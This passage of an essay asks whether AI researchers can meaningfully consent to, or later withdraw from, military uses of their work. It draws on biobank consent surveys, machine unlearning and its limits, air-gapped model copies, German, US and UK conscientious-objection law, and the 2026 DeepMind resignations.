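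Trust made a difference too. People with a better opinion of medical research were more willing to donate, and those who worried about privacy were less willing. Similarly, in the CSET survey, AI professionals with more trust in political institutions were more positive about defence work. A researcher who trusts the government may accept a vague description that a less trusting colleague would refuse, and both choices may be sensible given their beliefs.

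### How narrow the description has to be

Asking about every use separately would tell donors more than general consent does, but many people also object to that. The same survey offered people five ways for a biobank to ask for consent. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that 44 per cent found blanket consent unacceptable and 43 per cent found study-by-study consent unacceptable. Fewer people rejected two compromises. Twenty-nine per cent rejected general consent with information about current projects and a right to withdraw, and 35 per cent rejected a version that let donors exclude types of research from a short list.

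The fewest people, 28 per cent, rejected general consent with a warning that some people have moral concerns about some research. This is a difficulty for the view that consent must name the uses, because the warning names none. The survey's wording may explain part of the result, as respondents read that exclusions might cost more and leave less money for research. They were also judging what policy would be good for everyone, not what they would need to know themselves. A third of those willing to donate under blanket consent still thought it unacceptable as a policy.

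Ethics committees give a better idea of how much detail is enough. In *Consent requirements for research with human tissue*, Colledge, De Massougnes and Elger (2018) asked committee members in French-speaking Switzerland which options should appear on a biobank's consent form. They collected 31 questionnaires, including one that a committee answered as a group. Sixteen respondents would let donors agree to any future medical research, 14 would not, and one was unsure. Twenty-five accepted an option limited to research on colorectal cancer, and the same number accepted one limited to research on a single gene.

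Narrowing the purpose from all of medicine to one disease satisfied most of the doubters, and narrowing it further satisfied no more of them overall. The sample is too small to generalize much to other ethics committees, but the pattern is what one would expect if people mainly want to know what kind of thing they are agreeing to. A few members wanted exact details of the project under every option, and no list of categories would satisfy them.

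Members of the same Swiss committee sometimes gave opposite answers about blanket consent. Opponents called it too vague for a donor to make a proper decision. The only supporter who gave a reason said that hospital patients must expect researchers to use their samples unless they sign a refusal. This resembles the argument that accepting a job at an AI company is consent enough, and it has the same weakness, because not every patient expects their samples to be used.

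Committees elsewhere have had similar doubts. *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2014) reports on 44 interviews and six group discussions in Ghana and Kenya. Most participants wanted to move away from blanket consent. One committee member in Ghana said that nobody can consent to something unknown. Another described a compromise in which a donor to a malaria study agrees to later malaria research but not to HIV research.

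Miranda Montoya, Bravo Chamorro and colleagues interviewed 24 members of nine ethics review committees in Colombia for *A blank check or a global public good?* (2022). Most were uneasy about consent that left open both what future research would be for and who would do it, though 15 had approved at least one study that used this kind of broad consent. They thought setting the rules for oversight in advance would ease some of their concerns. An AI researcher could likewise reasonably ask what the model is for and which agency will use it.

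Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues' interviews with 22 German patients show why general approval can mislead. Twelve spoke well of broad consent, and some thought it would be unethical not to reuse the data. But one was happy to release data for research on their own disease, and others complained that broad consent lasted too long. A yes-or-no survey would have recorded many of these people as supporters, but not what they supported.

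### How rare objections add up

Even a researcher who would refuse very few of the government's uses of her model will probably object to at least one if there are many. If she would refuse 1 per cent of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance that the first 100 include at least one she would refuse is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. After 300 uses it is about 95 per cent. This weakens the case a company could make that staff don't need a list because nearly all the uses are harmless.

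The result is the same as for one refused task in a thousand over 1,000 tasks, because in both cases she should expect an average of one such task. Being told that ninety-nine per cent of uses are fine should reassure someone who is agreeing to a single use chosen at random, but not someone who is agreeing to all of them.

The calculation assumes that the uses are independent, so that knowing she would refuse one doesn't change the chance that she would refuse the next. That is probably wrong, because an office that selects targets probably does so every day, while a supply depot may never do it. Suppose instead that the 100 uses come from five offices with 20 uses each, and that each office has a 1 per cent chance of doing only things she would refuse and otherwise does none of them. The chance that she has helped with at least one such use is then 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. On average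 she would still refuse one use in 100, but usually she would refuse none and occasionally 20.

Naming categories of use is more helpful when the uses a researcher would refuse are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose she would refuse one use in a hundred, and nine out of ten of those are target selection. A contract that ruled out target selection would reduce the share she would refuse to about one in a thousand. The chance of at least one such use among 100 independent uses would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the contract allows target selection and the company tells her so, the chance stays the same, but she can decide in advance whether to accept most of that risk.

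The 1 per cent also has to be her own refusal rate. Suppose one researcher in 100 is a pacifist who refuses every military use, and the other 99 refuse none. The average refusal rate is 1 per cent, but the chance of helping with a military use they would refuse is 100 per cent for the pacifist and zero for everyone else.

Some tissue donors had few or no objections and others had many. If each person's answers to the seven cases had been independent and had matched the averages, fewer than 3 per cent would have accepted all seven, but at least 321 of the 1,593 people who answered the general question did (about 20 per cent).

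### From survey answers to one person's consent

People don't always follow through on their survey answers. Several DeepMind staff resigned in 2026 over Google's military work (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026), but the share was far below the 31 per cent of survey respondents who said in 2019 that they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because Google hasn't said it is building such weapons. Even so, a company would be foolish to plan for a third of its researchers to leave.

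The gap between what researchers say in surveys and what they do matters less for consent than for predicting resignations. A researcher risks nothing by answering a survey, so her answer may be a fairly good guide to what she would permit if she were free to choose. Her conduct also depends on whether she needs the job to pay her mortgage or keep her visa. If she says she would refuse to help with surveillance and then stays in her job, she hasn't necessarily changed her mind about surveillance.

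Tissue donors also differ from AI staff in being unpaid. A salaried engineer may accept uses of her work that would put off an unpaid donor, just as a printer may print leaflets for a party he would never give money to. The donors' answers show that naming a purpose can change a decision, but they can't be used to estimate how many AI staff would change theirs.

No survey can show whether a particular researcher consented. Even if 58 per cent of her colleagues strongly oppose work on autonomous weapons, she may be happy to do it. But if a survey shows that many people would change their answer after learning of a use, a reasonable person would probably want to know about it, so the employer should tell everyone and then has to ask each of them for consent.

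### The uses a valid consent would name

A company should name a use separately if a substantial minority of the people who accept the general description would refuse that use. It should divide the use further only where the extra detail would change more answers. The legal rules for broad consent are similar, with broad categories for most research and separate mention of sensitive kinds. The list of separately named uses would be fairly short for a general-purpose model that a defence department uses in secret.

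- **Attacking people.** The form should ask separately about a model that attacks without a person's approval and one that recommends targets to a person who decides, because some engineers would accept only the second.
- **Surveillance.** It should say whether the model may search bulk data, and whether the people it searches for include residents of the researcher's own country.
- **Other help in combat.** The headset experiment suggests that many people who are content with defence work in general would refuse this, even when the model isn't choosing targets.
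- **Nuclear weapons.** Any part in commanding them or advising on their use needs its own line, given how strongly even security practitioners feel about it.
- **Intelligence analysis and cyber operations.** Surveys say little about how AI researchers see these. About 40 per cent of those in the CSET survey said a defensive purpose would make them more willing, so the form should at least say whether the operations include attacks.
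- **Support work.** Supplies, maintenance, translation and office tasks can share one line, as long as it says that the customer is a military one. Few researchers strongly object to logistics, but a pacifist might.

The fictional company's notice covers some of this but omits nuclear weapons, cyber operations and help for soldiers in combat. All three would fall under the company's admission that the law allows "other uses that you might refuse to help with". A researcher who would refuse one of them can't tell from that sentence whether to object, so the company would need to name all three in the notice before counting her signature as consent to them.

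## Whether consent can be withdrawn after the model is built

A researcher may accept a notice that names every use of her work, then change her mind a year later. A participant in medical research could withdraw at that point, and Hansson and his colleagues make the right to withdraw a condition of broad consent. At an AI company, how much the researcher can take back depends on what she wants to withdraw.

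| What she withdraws | Whose agreement she needs | What stays in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her future labour | Nobody's, once she has worked her notice | Everything she has already made |
| Her work on one project | Her manager's, unless the law lets her refuse | Her other work, which may go into the same model |
| A past contribution | The company's, and that of any customer with its own copy | Usually all of it |
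| Her public association with the product | Nobody's for what she says from now on, but the company's or an editor's for documents that already carry her name | The product |

### Removing a method from a finished model

The hypothetical researcher contributed a training method. A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine which words it produces in reply to a request. Training changes these numbers slightly, many thousands of times, until the output is closer to what the engineers want. Training on her pairs of requests and answers changed billions of weights, which also store what the model learned about French grammar and chemistry. No group of weights holds only her method, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting part of the model.

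The company could go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training with her method began, and repeat everything that followed without it. This would be expensive and would discard whatever her colleagues later built on her work. Her colleagues would also still know her idea. If the company has used answers from the improved model to train a newer one, as developers often do, the newer model has learned from her work without being trained on her examples.

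A safety researcher might not want to withdraw her contribution even if she could. Suppose she trained the model to refuse to help plan attacks on civilians, and now objects to the company's military contract. If the company removed her work, the copy on the classified network would be more likely to help with such attacks. She has more reason to fear that the company will weaken her work at a customer's request, since Google has reportedly promised to help the government adjust its filters.

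### What machine unlearning can do

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. A person in the European Union can ask a company to erase her personal data, but deleting that data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

The surest way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to delete the data and train again from the beginning. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They divide the data into separate portions, train one model on each, and combine the models' answers. To remove one person's data, they retrain only the model that was trained on it. With 20 equal portions, this takes about a twentieth of the work. But the company has to divide the data before training starts, and companies normally train a large language model on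 all its data together.

For large models, engineers mostly rely on approximations. They may continue training with the goal reversed for the unwanted text, which makes the model less likely to reproduce it, and use other text to preserve its other abilities. This can make information harder to reach without removing it, as Zhang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83 per cent after quantization to four bits per weight. A customer who quantized a model to fit on their own computers might undo the unlearning by accident.

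Even perfect unlearning wouldn't give the hypothetical researcher what she wants, because it removes the influence of data and her main contribution is a method. The company could erase the influence of every request she collected and still apply her method to requests that somebody else collected. Engineers could instead train the model to follow long instructions badly, but that would also undo the work of everyone else who improved the same ability.

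Unlearning is more useful to someone who contributed a distinct body of facts. A biologist who wrote training examples about one virus could reasonably ask the company to remove the examples' influence on the model and to tell her how it tested the removal. She still couldn't check a copy of the model on a closed network.

### Copies that the supplier can't recall

A supplier that keeps the weights on its own computers and gives customers remote access can end that access quickly or replace the model with another version. OpenAI describes such an arrangement and may end its contract after a breach. Once a supplier has delivered weights to an air-gapped network, it can ask for them back but can't switch the model off remotely, as Anthropic told a court about Claude. If a company publishes weights for anyone to download, it can't even find out who has a copy.

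The supplier of an air-gapped model can still refuse to send updates. New models overtake old ones within months, so a department with a two-year-old copy would have a poor tool by current standards. But an old copy may be good enough for the use a researcher objects to, such as sorting through a list of names.

These powers belong to the company. If the company cut off a customer whenever one contributor changed her mind, every contributor would have a veto, and some people reject consent as a test for that reason. Turner's 12-month licences for closed networks would give staff a chance to object together whenever the company decided whether to renew one. A defence department may resist such terms because a supplier that can withdraw its model raises much the same worry as the possible refusals that counted against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

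### Withdrawing from a biobank

A participant who withdraws from UK Biobank can ask for no further contact, no further access to her health records, or no further use of her samples and data. If she chooses the last, the biobank destroys her remaining samples, as far as it can trace them, and leaves her data out of new studies. It can't remove her data from finished studies. Similarly, when Texas agreed to destroy its stored blood spots, it couldn't erase what anyone had already learned from them.

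A researcher's contribution to a finished model is as hard to remove as one biobank donor's share of a study's results, which combine measurements from thousands of people. But the donor's stored blood is in a separate tube with a code on it, so if she withdraws, she can expect that nobody will start a new study with it. The AI researcher has no such protection, because an officer can put her work to a new use whenever he types a prompt.

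A researcher can validly consent to a use of her work that she can't stop later. Someone who gives a kidney to her brother can change her mind until the operation but not afterwards, and her consent is valid because the surgeon tells her so beforehand. A person who can't correct a mistake later needs a clearer warning at the start. The fictional company's notice leaves out what happens to finished work when a researcher changes her mind. The company could add a warning such as "If you leave or move to another project, your finished work will stay in our models and in every copy we have delivered."

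A company could also offer something like the biobank's promise of no further use, by agreeing to keep a departing researcher's unreleased data and tools out of models for classified customers. This would be practical for a separate dataset, but not for a general method her colleagues already use.

### A recommended right to leave a project

For a researcher who wants to keep her job, the most useful kind of withdrawal is to stop working on one project. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), adopted in November 2017, supports a right to do this. Paragraph 16(a)(iii) covers science that undermines human welfare, dignity or human rights, and "dual use" science, which usually means work with both civilian and military applications. Researchers in these fields "have the right to withdraw from those projects if their conscience so dictates". They also have a right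 and a responsibility to express and report their concerns.

The text covers researchers regardless of their employer's legal status, including those at private companies. Under it, employers should protect researchers from retribution and set up mechanisms such as ethics review boards. An employer that thinks it must depart from any of these rights should specify the cases "as explicitly and narrowly as possible". A company that wanted every engineer to support its defence work would therefore have to tell them so plainly, and couldn't rely on a contract that only gives it ownership of what they make.

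A researcher can't sue her employer under UNESCO's recommendations, because UNESCO only recommends that governments pass suitable laws and urge other employers to follow the same rules. The United States, where most of the suppliers are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

The word "projects" is also a problem with general-purpose models. Such a model is dual use in the ordinary sense, and the whole model is the project. To withdraw from it, the hypothetical researcher would have to give up her speciality.

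A refusal works better when the military task is a separate piece of work. In 2018 a group of Google engineers refused to build an air gap that the company needed for sensitive government contracts. Bloomberg reported that Google postponed the work. The engineers could identify what they were refusing, and for a while the company lacked something the government required. The refusal only delayed the air gap, which Google had by 2025.

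### The German rule on conscience

Employees in Germany have something closer to an enforceable right. An employer there can decide what work a general job description includes, but must do so fairly. Because the constitution protects freedom of conscience, a fair decision has to consider any serious moral objection the employee has disclosed.

A leading case is the Federal Labour Court's judgment of 24 May 1989, which Kort (1990), in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, treats as a case about conscience and protection against dismissal. According to published accounts, physicians at a drug company refused to work on an anti-nausea compound after learning that the company saw a possible use for it in nuclear war, where it might relieve soldiers of the symptoms of radiation sickness. The company dismissed them. The court held that an employer may not assign work that puts an employee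 in an avoidable conflict of conscience, though it may be able to dismiss her if it has no other work she can do.

This case is unusually similar to an AI researcher's situation. The compound had an ordinary medical purpose, and any military use would have depended on other people. German courts can therefore take a researcher's objection to a downstream use seriously, even when the task itself is harmless. But the physicians knew about the possible military use, while an AI researcher may not know how their work could be used.

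The same court explained the rule more fully in *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), a case about a Muslim shop assistant. He had joined the company in 1995 to work at its car wash, and moved to its store when the car wash closed. In 2008 he refused an order to return to the drinks department because he believed his religion forbade him to stack alcohol, and the company dismissed him. He had stacked alcohol before, which the company argued undermined his objection.

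The judges disagreed. They defined a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, about good and evil, that a person feels absolutely bound to follow. A court can ask whether the conviction is genuine, but not whether it is sensible or widely shared. The assistant's earlier compliance didn't count against him, because he said that the work had increasingly troubled him and that he had decided to follow his faith strictly. He was entitled to refuse the order, but the judges sent the case back to a lower court to find out whether the company could have given him other work, such as stocking bread or vegetables. If it couldn't, the dismissal might still be lawful, even though he had done nothing wrong.

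This partly answers the view that accepting a job is consent enough. The court gives some weight to the fact that people accept some limits on their freedom when they sign an employment contract, but it doesn't treat the signature, or years of cooperation, as a permanent waiver. Someone who could have foreseen the conflict may still object later if her convictions have changed.

The exception is an employee who knew when she signed that her beliefs would prevent her from doing any of the work. She normally can't rely on those beliefs later without breaching good faith. The employer also has to do less to find her another job if the conflict was foreseeable. A frank notice about classified work would therefore improve a new employee's consent but weaken any later claim to a transfer. That is fair if she had a real choice when she signed, but a company shouldn't present the notice as purely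 a benefit to her.

### The Munich tram

The most recent test concerned a tram that advertises careers in the German armed forces. Munich's public transport company has run it in camouflage colours since August 2024, with a slogan that means roughly "Do what really counts". ArbG München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), a ruling of the city's labour court dated 20 May, decided whether a pacifist had to drive it.

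The driver had worked for the company since 2016, and the state had recognised him as a conscientious objector in 1993. In January 2025 he and two colleagues told management that they couldn't drive the tram in good conscience. Management said it could make no exceptions. That May he found himself on the tram and radioed the dispatcher, who arranged a swap at the end of the line. The company sent him a written reprimand. He sued to have it removed from his file. The two sides settled that part, which left the court to decide whether he had to drive the tram in future.

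The judges believed him, partly because of his record as an objector and his approach to management before the dispute began. They then weighed his conscience against the company's freedom to run its business, and three considerations counted against him.

1. Driving past people with an advertisement is a long way from shooting at them. Armed service is at the centre of a pacifist's freedom of conscience, and the court gives an objection less weight the further the work is from that centre.
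2. The company could easily have arranged his shifts around one tram, but it would then have had to treat its roughly 5,000 employees equally. More of them might object to driving, cleaning or repairing vehicles because of the advertisements on them.
3. He had been assigned to the tram only once in about a year and three quarters. The court called this very significant and said that it would have to judge regular assignments differently.

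It concluded that he must drive the tram. An appeal to the higher labour court in Munich was pending at the end of August 2026.

The second consideration is the least convincing, because only three of about 650 drivers had objected, and the court weighed one man's conscience partly against the inconvenience of objectors who might never appear. An AI company would still surely use the argument, because thousands of its employees may work on one model, and removing one engineer's work from a model is much harder than giving a driver a different tram.

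The third consideration would help an engineer who works on the model every day, because her conflict is constant. The first could help or hurt her. Improving instruction following is remote from a battlefield, but a model that recommends targets has more to do with killing than a recruitment advertisement does.

### Objecting to a task whose purpose is secret

German law requires an employee who refuses work to describe a concrete and serious conflict of conscience. She must also make clear beyond doubt which of her duties the conflict affects, so that the employer can tell what work it may still give her. The tram driver could point to vehicle number 2804, but an engineer who improves a general-purpose model can't identify the days on which her work will serve a use she finds wrong.

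A researcher who objects only to some military uses has a weaker claim to withdraw consent than one who objects to all of them, because the details of use are secret. A pacifist needs to know only that the contract exists, and her objection clearly covers all her work on the model. A colleague who accepts target selection only if officers check it carefully can't show that this condition has been violated, because the officers' checks are secret.

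Because the pacifist's claim covers the whole model, her employer may have no other work for someone with her skills and could then lawfully dismiss her. She is more likely to keep her job if the company also trains separate models for civilian customers and can move her to one of those.

Courts could reduce the unfairness. German judges sometimes require the better-informed party to supply facts that the other side cannot discover. A judge could ask an AI company to show that a model's classified uses are compatible with the engineer's stated convictions, and count it against the company if it refused. But this wouldn't help much if the company had no access to the network and didn't know the uses either. A certificate from a cleared reviewer might sometimes be enough, for example if the engineer objected only to domestic surveillance.

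In *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*, Witschen describes a limit on freedom of conscience that bears on all these cases. He considers German pacifists who withheld the share of their taxes that paid for the armed forces, and opponents of nuclear power who withheld part of their electricity bills. He argues that a person who designs or sells weapons is directly responsible for doing so, while a taxpayer isn't directly responsible for how a government spends money she was forced to pay. An AI researcher is somewhere between the two, because she chooses to do the work herself but, like the taxpayer, has no control over what others do with it.

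Witschen also discusses the lawyer Adolf Arndt, who thought that conscience entitles people to refuse an act but not to act on their beliefs. On Arndt's account, a person who thinks rearmament is sinful has no right to obstruct it, but the state may not make her carry it out herself. Witschen finds this too restrictive as a general rule, though he agrees that forcing someone to act against her conscience is worse than stopping her from acting on it. This distinction supports an AI researcher's right to refuse further work much more strongly than a demand that the company remove what she has already made.

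### Refusal under US and UK law

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Many states make an exception for an employee who refuses to violate clear public policy, but this may help little, as *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980) shows. Grace Pierce, a physician, refused to continue developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which she feared was unsafe for children. New Jersey's highest court recognised the exception but ruled against her, because no law or professional code clearly prohibited the research. An engineer who objects to "any lawful use" would probably fail for the same reason, since no statute prohibits a lawful use.

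Religious objectors are better protected. Federal law requires employers to accommodate a worker's religion unless this would impose a substantial burden on the business, and regulators treat some secular moral beliefs as religious if people hold them as strongly as religious ones. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness had resigned after his foundry moved him to a department that made tank turrets, and Indiana had refused him unemployment benefits. He said he would have been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons, but not the turrets. The US Supreme Court held that the state could not deny him benefits for this and that it was not for judges to call the line he drew unreasonable.

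That reasoning would suit an AI researcher who accepts general work but not direct help with killing, though Thomas won benefits and not his old job. He could also see that he was making turrets. Working on a general-purpose model is like making the steel, and nobody tells the researcher when the model is used in a weapon.

In the United Kingdom, where DeepMind has its headquarters, the Equality Act 2010 protects serious philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In a 2009 ruling, a tribunal mentioned pacifism as a possible example. This doesn't give staff a general right to refuse tasks, because an employer can defend a rule that disadvantages pacifists by showing that it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. A company would argue that it can't maintain a separate model for each employee who objects.

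### Three resignations from DeepMind

A researcher who has no right to refuse can still resign. Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in 2026 over Google's military work. Turner's and Liguori's accounts show that people can withdraw from quite different things.

Turner's complaint was chiefly about broken commitments. In the introduction to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that powerful people and institutions abandoned their promises about AI ethics under pressure. His concern began before the Pentagon deal. After federal officers killed at least two people in January, he objected to Google's part in supplying US immigration enforcement. He raised this with Jeff Dean over lunch and eventually messaged the chief executive directly. He still asks how anyone who signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons can remain at the company.

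Liguori objected to more than the Pentagon contract. She told Biddle that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people, or build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". She began to question her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. In her resignation letter she wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to benefit society overall, and she called the race to deploy AI agents in present conditions a "net evil". A transfer to a civilian project would not have resolved her objection, as it would have if she had objected only to the Pentagon contract.

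She resigned in October, about six months after the deal. Until then, a manager might have taken her staying as acceptance, although she had stopped work in protest the day after the news.

Google replied to the October resignations with its statement to the BBC about contract reviews and channels for concerns. Turner reports that after the company signed the deal, Demis Hassabis insisted that its AI principles "haven't changed". That could be true of the principles published in 2025, but not of the 2018 version.

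Leaving ended the researchers' contributions to Google's models and let them speak more freely. Turner could publish a long account that named executives, and Liguori urged her colleagues to "stay human". Leaving is the most complete way to end a public association with a product, though papers and technical reports will still carry a former employee's name. Some companies have tried to restrict what former staff say. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

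The resignations did not take the models out of use, and none of them is known to have changed the contract, which Google had already signed. Google kept whatever methods the three had developed, but it lost people who were prepared to argue with it from inside. Dean stayed, and Turner records that Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit. His position as one of Google's most senior scientists probably gave it more weight.

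Many resignations would have more effect than three, because a company needs researchers to build its next model. If enough researchers refused to work on anything intended for a classified network, the government would keep the copy it already has, but that copy would slowly become outdated.
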